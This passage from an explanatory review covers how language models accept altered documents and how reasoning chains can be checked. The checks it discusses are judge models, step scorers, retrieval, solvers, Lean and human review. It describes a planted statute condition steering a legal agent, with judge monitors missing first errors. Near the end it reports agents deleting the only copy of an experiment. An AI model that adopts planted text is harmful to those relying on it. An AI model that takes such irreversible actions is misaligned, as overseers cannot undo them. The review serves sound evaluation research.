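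- Parametric Override Index (POI) = 1 − (*R* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)
- Citation Sycophancy Index (CSI) = 1 − (*G* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

The POI measures how well a model retains the answers it could give from memory, and the CSI measures how far its performance falls when false texts replace genuine ones. Low values mean weak resistance. The table shows two of the seven models, with values in percent. The medical rows come from a parallel test on MedQA, and their indices are calculated from the published accuracies.

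| Model and field | From memory | Genuine texts | Altered texts | POI | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, law | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 43.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 78.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 | 35.2 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 41.2 |

In law, GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger than Llama and was trained to reason, gave up correct knowledge more readily. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that reasoning models tend to rationalise the text they receive instead of questioning it.

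However, the indices are a poor way to compare models. The POI simplifies to (1 − *R*) / (1 − *A*), which is the error rate from memory divided by the error rate with altered texts. A model with little knowledge makes many errors from memory, so its index stays high. In medicine, the altered texts lowered Llama's accuracy by 51 points and GPT-OSS's by only 29, yet GPT-OSS has the lower POI.

The accuracies themselves still support the finding in law, where GPT-OSS did worse than Llama with altered texts. But Llama may seem more resistant partly because it makes less use of any text, since genuine texts also helped it less. Its 31.8% accuracy with altered texts is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS scored well below 25%, which suggests that it followed the altered texts closely.

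The scores also show little sign of a steady decline with model size. The other five models scored between 13.7% and 20.3% with altered texts, and the smallest, Qwen3-4B, scored 17.7%. A language model wrote the questions, and three other models, rather than lawyers, audited 100 of them.

### Whether reasoning helps

Other evidence favours reasoning models. Their accuracy fell the least when Bedi and colleagues removed the right option from exam questions. In Omar and colleagues' study, the three reasoning models chose the genuine guideline 71.2% of the time, against 57.4% for the other 18 models. Three models is a very small sample, and the paper gives two p-values for this comparison, one below 0.001 and the other 0.054.

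Zhou and colleagues varied the reasoning effort within the same model:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None → medium | 39.6 → 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low → medium | 42.6 → 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low → high | 61.7 → 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal → medium | 37.5 → 54.0 |

These results can be reconciled if reasoning mainly improves inference. Removing an exam option leaves every fact in the question true, so a model that reasons well can still find the answer. A false statute gives the model a false premise, so good reasoning from it leads to the wrong conclusion. To notice the error, the model needs something to compare the text with, such as a second document or its own knowledge. GPT-OSS could answer 84% of the medical questions from memory, but it probably knew much less about fishing rules from 1983.

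Knowledge alone does not make a model robust. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about two-thirds of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and more reasoning made this slightly worse. Training may also affect how much weight a model gives to the text in front of it. Molfetta and colleagues ran GPT-OSS at its low reasoning setting, so their result may not hold when the model has more reasoning with which to check. However, the Gemini figures are a reason not to assume that GPT-OSS would do better.

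### How one falsehood spreads through a chain

Suppose the borrower's side gives the lender's agent an altered copy of the statute. The copy contains one invented condition, that a part payment restarts the six-year period only if the borrower also acknowledges the debt in writing. The agent might then reason as follows:

1. Under the statute, a part payment restarts the period only with a written acknowledgement.
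2. This condition protects borrowers from reviving an old debt by accident, so courts apply it strictly.
3. The reference number on the bank transfer is not a written acknowledgement, so the £50 did not restart the period.
4. The claim is late, and the courts' strict approach confirms this.

In step 1, the agent accepts the planted condition. In step 2, it invents a purpose for the condition and a related judicial practice, which it cites as support in step 4. The memo seems to give two reasons for its conclusion, but both depend on the same false sentence. A reviewer who checks only whether step 3 follows from step 1 will find nothing wrong. Deleting the altered statute from the file may not solve the problem if step 2 remains in the agent's notes.

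AI systems have also described an invented disease as real outside the laboratory. Researchers made up an eye condition, bixonimania, to test them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these responses answered questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention the disease.

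*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the fake papers about bixonimania as genuine sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. People can make this mistake without AI. The journal paper was later withdrawn, but until then a model searching for confirmation of the disease could have found it in a peer-reviewed source.

### When a claim cannot be verified

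An agent that receives the altered statute and can't open the official text should say what its answer depends on. It could tell the lawyer that the claim is late if the copy is genuine, that the £50 probably restarted the period if it isn't, and that the official text will settle the matter. The lawyer could check that text in a few minutes. A memo that attached such a condition to every fact would be useless, so the agent should do so only for information that would change the answer if it were false, especially if it conflicts with other evidence or comes from someone who benefits from it.

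Doctors sometimes have to act before anyone can verify what a patient says. If a patient reports a serious penicillin allergy that is not in her records, believing her when she is mistaken usually means using a less suitable antibiotic, but ignoring a real allergy could kill her. If another patient says he normally takes a very high dose of an opioid, wrongly believing him is the more dangerous mistake. What to do with an unverified claim therefore depends on both how likely it is to be true and how much harm each mistake would cause.

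Rejecting too many documents also lowers accuracy. In the legal test, genuine texts raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 29.9 points, a gain it would lose by ignoring every document. If a random share *q* of the texts is false, using them all gives an accuracy of 92.5 − 79.1*q* percent, which is better than the 62.6% from memory until about 38% of the texts are false. In the medical test, where genuine texts added only 2.3 points, the limit is about 7%. These limits assume that all errors are equally serious and that the false texts are random, whereas an opponent would falsify the texts that decide the case.

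Hong and colleagues' experiment with misleading sentences showed that a test containing only false claims can reward models for dismissing every claim. False claims from patients had a low success rate, but this would be dangerous if the models also dismissed patients who were telling the truth. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text, but the models got 18.7% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong.

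Models handle false claims better when they look them up than when they guess whether to trust them. On Zhou and colleagues' hardest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its right answers to false claims without web search and 16.1% with it. The smaller Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search, so a model also has to recognise when the sources it finds contradict the false claim.

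## What can check or repair a chain

Every way of checking a chain misses some kinds of error. For example, looking up a claim can show that it is false, but not whether the next step follows from it.

| Checker | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Little, unless it gets new information | Errors that come from its own gaps in knowledge or judgement |
| A judge model | The chain looks right to another model | Errors that both models would make |
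| A model trained to score steps | The steps resemble steps labelled correct in its training | Kinds of error that were absent from its training |
| Retrieved sources | A source supports the claim | Bad inferences, missing steps, errors in the source |
| A solver or proof checker | The conclusion follows from the formal premises | False premises and mistranslated rules |
| A human expert | A competent person found no error | Errors the expert overlooks or has no time to find |

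### Asking the model to look again

The easiest check to run is to have a model review its own reasoning. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, describes how early optimism about this method faded. A widely cited study found that models do not reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Later studies found exceptions in narrower cases, such as when the model checks its answer against the key conditions in the question.

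The survey also describes a 2025 comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected a larger share of its own errors (26.8%) than the strongest did (16.7%). GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and the strongest model 94%. The proposed explanation is that a strong model's few remaining errors lie deeper in its reasoning. If so, self-correction could become less effective as models improve.

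On 100 questions, GPT-3.5 would make 34 errors and fix nine, leaving 25. The strongest model would make six and fix one, leaving five. But if its review also changed one of its 94 right answers to a wrong one, the number of errors would be back to six.

Outside feedback seems to help more. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents that repaired software, worked in a command-line terminal or analysed biological data. After a first error, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the error in about one run in seven.

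In the software tasks, the agents failed to catch the error through their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of the tasks. They could see from failing tests and error messages that something was wrong. In the terminal tasks, they usually noticed the error but solved only 19%, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to poorer feedback. The terminal tasks may also have been harder, and the researchers describe this comparison as directional. The result is still a concern for medicine and law, because a wrong diagnosis or a misread statute produces no error message.

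### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

An agent gets this feedback through its scaffold. Chen and colleagues claim in their survey that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the scaffold and less on the model. They support this by describing methods for catching failures and counting the papers about those methods. But they also say that measuring how much the model and the scaffold each contribute is one of the field's main unsolved problems, so their claim is stronger than their evidence.

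Other results are mixed on how much the scaffold matters. The choice of scaffold greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but it explained only 1.5% of the variation in Ríos-García and colleagues' study of scientific agents. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure under four scaffolds, and the differences between scaffolds corresponded to differences in the tasks. Because the scaffolds did not all run the same tasks, this does not rule out an effect of the scaffold.

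These results are compatible if a scaffold's effect depends on what it adds. Ríos-García and colleagues' two scaffolds differed mainly in the format of tool calls. In contrast, Astra's better scaffold preserved its hidden reasoning, and the software in Feng and colleagues' diagnostic study supplied reference notes. A scaffold that gives a model information it lacks, or a test that can reveal its errors, should help more than one that only changes the format of its requests. In the simple model of compounding errors, repairing 80% of errors more than doubled the success rate over 100 steps, but this requires a way to detect them.

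Developers rarely test the model's planning, which produces the chain. The survey cites a study of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications, in which tools and workflows took up more than 70% of the testing effort and planning less than 5%.

### Judge models and the first error

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Two annotators independently marked the first error in each run, meaning the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path to a solution. A third annotator settled disagreements. Six frontier models then had to decide whether each run contained an error and, if so, find the first one.

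| Judge | Detection, software (F1, %) | Detection, terminal (F1, %) | First error found, software (%) | First error found, terminal (%) | First error found, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1 | 88.1 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 87.8 | 12.1 | 32.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.8 | 88.2 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 63.2 |
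| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9 | 85.2 | 17.9 | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 65.0 | 82.4 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 52.6 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that really contain an error, with recall, the share of runs with an error that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judges scored far higher at detecting failures than at locating them, but the detection scores overstate their skill. About half of the software runs and three-quarters of the terminal runs contained an error, so a program that flagged every run would score 67.5% on software and 85.7% on terminal. Only GPT-5.5 beat that baseline on the software runs, and no judge beat it by more than three points on either set. The science runs are better evidence of skill, because the judges scored between 65.8% and 80.0% while flagging every run would score 54.3%, although only 38 of those runs contained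 an error.

The judges also had different biases. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs but also about 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the faulty runs and 17% of the sound ones.

Judges often came close to the first error without finding it. In 48.7% of the faulty software runs, GPT-5.5 chose a step within three of the first error. That could still save a reviewer time, since they could first check the seven steps around the judge's guess instead of reading the whole run, which averages 28 steps.

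Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors get harder to locate as runs get longer. The best judge found the first error in 63.2% of the science runs, which averaged 10 steps, but in 26.8% of the software runs, which averaged 28. However, the terminal runs were longer than the software runs, at 33 steps, and the best score on them was slightly higher. A judge is also more likely to guess the right step by chance in a run of 10 steps than in one of 28. The paper states that the effect holds within each field, but the figure it cites for this is a placeholder.

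*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a cleaner test of the effect of length. The task, summing a triangle of numbers, can be made longer without changing the kind of work. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, a method that checks the steps in order scored 99.4% on the smallest triangles and 46.6% on the largest. Length does make errors harder to find, at least in this task.

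### Tracing an error back to its source

Wang and colleagues observe that an error may become visible only after the step that caused it. In the case of the woman with swollen knuckles, step 3 wrongly rules out rheumatoid arthritis because of one negative test, and step 4 dismisses her positive anti-CCP test. A judge that reads the steps in order may accept step 3 and object only to step 4.

Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), uses an existing language model without further training:

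1. The model checks whether the question and earlier steps support each step, and whether that step supports the next one.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits it and the next step into smaller parts and checks them again.
3. Starting from the earliest problem that remains, the model lists up to five steps that may have caused it.
4. It rewrites each of these steps and checks whether the problem disappears.
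5. It weighs the results and names one step as the first error.

In the rewriting test, a chain may still look inconsistent after the model repairs the right step. For example, if the model corrects step 3 to say that the negative result does not rule out the disease, step 3 no longer supports step 4.

The medical test used 450 reasoning chains, some with a deliberately inserted error. The table compares PRO with having the same model read the whole chain at once.

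| Model | First errors located, whole chain → PRO (%) | Correct chains accepted, whole chain → PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.8 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.1 → 38.2 | 84.9 → 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9 → 42.2 | 33.3 → 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.6 → 27.1 | 95.6 → 86.7 |

On school arithmetic, PRO located between 68% and 81% of first errors, so medicine was much harder. With three of the four models, PRO found more medical errors than reading each chain as a whole did, but it also raised more false alarms. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 chains contain an error. At Qwen2.5-32B's rates, PRO would locate 40 of these errors and wrongly flag about 260 correct chains, while reading each chain as a whole would locate 18 and wrongly flag 12. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary review. None of the models tested is a current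 frontier model, and natural errors may be easier or harder to find than inserted ones.

### Models trained to score steps

Developers can also train a model to grade steps. Such a model is called a process reward model because its scores can serve as rewards in training other models. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the standard reference is work by Lightman and colleagues on mathematics problems. In that work, feedback on every step worked significantly better than feedback on final answers alone, but it required 800,000 human labels.

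Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on only 1,904 labelled software and terminal trajectories. Scout first learned to imitate explanations that Gemini 3 Flash had written with access to the correct labels. It then wrote its own analyses and received a reward for matching the labels.

Most steps in a trajectory are correct, so a badly designed reward can teach a model to approve everything. Let *A* be the share of correct steps that Scout accepts and *B* the share of wrong steps that it catches. A model that approves every step has *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, so averaging the two would still give it 0.5. Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead. For a run with an error, the reward is

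*r* = 0.7 × *A* × *B* + 0.3 × *V*

where *V* is 1 if Scout recognises that the run contains an error and 0 if it does not. Approving everything now earns nothing. Accepting 90% of the correct steps and catching half of the wrong ones earns 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3, or about 0.62.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located errors better than much larger judges, including in science runs, which it was not trained on. Scout can also choose among several attempts at a task. Its top-rated attempts succeeded on 90.2% of terminal tasks and 78.0% of software tasks, compared with 81.8% and 75.6% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain on terminal tasks is seven or eight tasks out of 89. Choosing among attempts can help only if at least one is right. The study included no medical or legal work.

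A step scorer can also learn to reward steps that only look plausible, which the survey associates with training that never checks steps against evidence. The survey also warns that the step scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share the same wrong assumptions about progress. Jung and colleagues' study of medical images ran this risk by using the same criteria for training and evaluation.

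### Retrieval timed to individual steps

Searching for sources at every step is slow and can bring in irrelevant text. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, use signals from inside the model to decide when to search. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and they found that its internal representation of a step changes more erratically from layer to layer when the step contains a factual error. Their system, PULSE, measures these changes after each step. If the changes suggest an error, PULSE searches for relevant passages and has the model rewrite the step.

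On medical exam questions, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PULSE caught 86% of the wrong steps, but about half of the steps it flagged contained no error. It checks for false claims, so a valid inference from a false premise can pass. It also needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used on models that are available only through a developer's service.

PULSE made 46% to 72% fewer searches than a system that searched at every step, depending on the model, and its average accuracy was within about a point of that system's. It raised Qwen's accuracy on one set of exam questions from 57.0% without search to 81.7%. That gain depends on unusual reference notes, which GPT-5.1 wrote with access to the questions, the correct answers and the model's own reasoning. The researchers removed statements that gave away answers, but the notes were still tailored to those questions.

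Public sources helped much less. On 500 published clinical cases, searching medical textbooks with PULSE lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 47.6%, and searching them at every step lowered it to 45.4%. On 600 exam questions with a better-matched medical reference, PULSE raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.5%, or 11 more correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the timing of searches mattered, using clinical cases and GPT-5.1's notes. Accuracy was 50.3% without searches, 55.3% with searches at random steps and 58.8% with PULSE. Timing helped, but more than half of the gain came from having the notes.

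### A solver applied to the lender's claim

A solver can check an inference with certainty, once someone has written the facts and rules as formal conditions. Suppose an agent concludes that the lender's claim is late. The solver might receive the following:

- Fact 1: the repayment fell due on 1 March 2018.
- Fact 2: the borrower paid £50 on 10 September 2021.
- Fact 3: the £50 was a part payment of this debt.
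- Fact 4: the lender sued on 2 June 2025.
- Rule 1: if a part payment of the debt came within six years of the due date, the period starts on the payment date; otherwise, it starts on the due date.
- Rule 2: a claim is in time exactly when the lender sues within six years of the start.
- Conclusion: the claim is not in time.

Under rule 1, the period starts on 10 September 2021. Under rule 2, the lender has until September 2027, so the claim is in time. This contradicts the conclusion, so the solver reports that the seven statements can't all be true. The agent then has to change at least one of them.

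The solver cannot check whether the statements are accurate. If the £50 was for a separate fee, fact 3 is false, but the solver will still prove that the claim is in time. A mistranslated rule can cause the same kind of error. Suppose the agent leaves out the condition that the payment must come within six years of the due date. The solver would then accept that a payment in September 2024 revived a claim that had already expired.

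*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, L4M, for Chinese criminal law. Like LexGuard, L4M uses separate models for the prosecution and the defence. These models extract facts and statutes, which a third model translates into conditions for a solver called Z3. If the conditions conflict, the solver returns a minimal set of conditions that cannot all be true, and the models revise it, up to three times. A final model writes the judgment.

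In one case, a man had sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six drug tablets. The solver tried the sentencing rules from the most to the least severe. It rejected the rule for 10 to 50 grams, which carries more than seven years in prison, and accepted the rule for small amounts without serious circumstances, which carries up to three. L4M proposed two years, while the court had imposed one year and two months. If the extraction model had written 20 grams instead of 2, the solver would have accepted the rule for 10 to 50 grams.

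L4M was better than other models at naming the statutes that applied. Its F1 was 0.75 for provisions on specific offences, against 0.70 for GPT-4o. For general provisions, such as those on repeat offenders and confessions, its F1 was 0.35, against 0.24 for the next-best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. But when the models had to find the statutes themselves, L4M's prison sentences were off by 17.3 months on average, slightly more than Claude's 16.0.

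Chen and colleagues credit the solver with much of L4M's performance, because the average error rose to 25.3 months without it. But the version without a solver scored exactly the same as GPT-4o with a search tool on all three measures, so the researchers may have removed more than the solver. They acknowledge that extraction errors carry through to the result. L4M also can't yet handle court decisions or deliberately vague provisions. Some medical guidelines are precise enough to be written as formal rules, as the programs used to train MedGuideX show, but a program still needs correct findings about the patient.

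A search tool can catch some errors that a solver misses, but it can't find facts that aren't online, such as what the borrower's £50 was for. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that looks up factual claims on the web and uses the Z3 solver to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. In the paper's example, a chain dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and subtracts that year from 2025. A logic check would accept the subtraction because it follows from the premise, but a web search can show that the launch was in 1990.

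### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematics suits formal checking better, because its premises are axioms and definitions rather than facts about a patient or a payment. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every inference against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from its axioms and definitions, unless the kernel has a bug, which is unlikely.

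A mathematician can rely on a proof that passes the kernel's check, regardless of who or what wrote it, even if an AI also produced hundreds of failed attempts. The proof is still reliable if the model's written explanation is wrong or unfaithful, because the kernel checks only the formal proof.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, because subtraction stops at zero. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem that does not mean what the accompanying paper claims. A proof may also rely on an extra axiom or contain a placeholder for an unproved step. Lean can reveal both by listing every assumption the proof depends on.

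Mathematicians therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but they can skip a proof that may run to thousands of lines. If only some of a paper's results have formal proofs, an expert has to check the rest in the usual way.

### The limits of human review

Human reviewers can check facts and translations that a solver does not verify, but long chains are hard for them too. Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a chain with errors to diagnose. Several called it too long, and four said they could not trace the conclusions back to their premises. Participants also looked for errors in different places, such as the initial plan, the key assumptions or passages where the model repeated itself.

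In the study by Rahman and colleagues, trained annotators agreed fairly well on whether a run contained an error (kappa 0.77) and which step contained the first one (0.73). But about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive error, because the failure built up gradually. Clinicians' agreement on written reasoning has also varied with the grading scale.

Human review is also limited by time. If each step took one minute to review, an invented rate, a 33-step run would take about half an hour and a 200-step run more than three hours. Reading only the end is risky, because the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs. A judge model could choose which runs people read, but its bias would determine what they miss. At the rates for software runs, GPT-5.5 would send them more than half of the sound runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 would leave out about two-thirds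 of the faulty ones.

A check that passes may also make reviewers less careful. In Chanda and colleagues' study, apparent support from a cited source seemed to have this effect on physicians. Similarly, a lawyer might skip reviewing the extracted facts after a solver's check passes, even though the solver cannot check those facts.

Some errors can't be repaired. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their trajectories, including some in runs that counted as solved, and three-quarters of the actions were irreversible. In one run, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. Reviewing the trajectory afterwards can identify the deletion but can't restore the data. For the same reason, a doctor or lawyer has to review an agent's prescription or court filing before the agent submits it.
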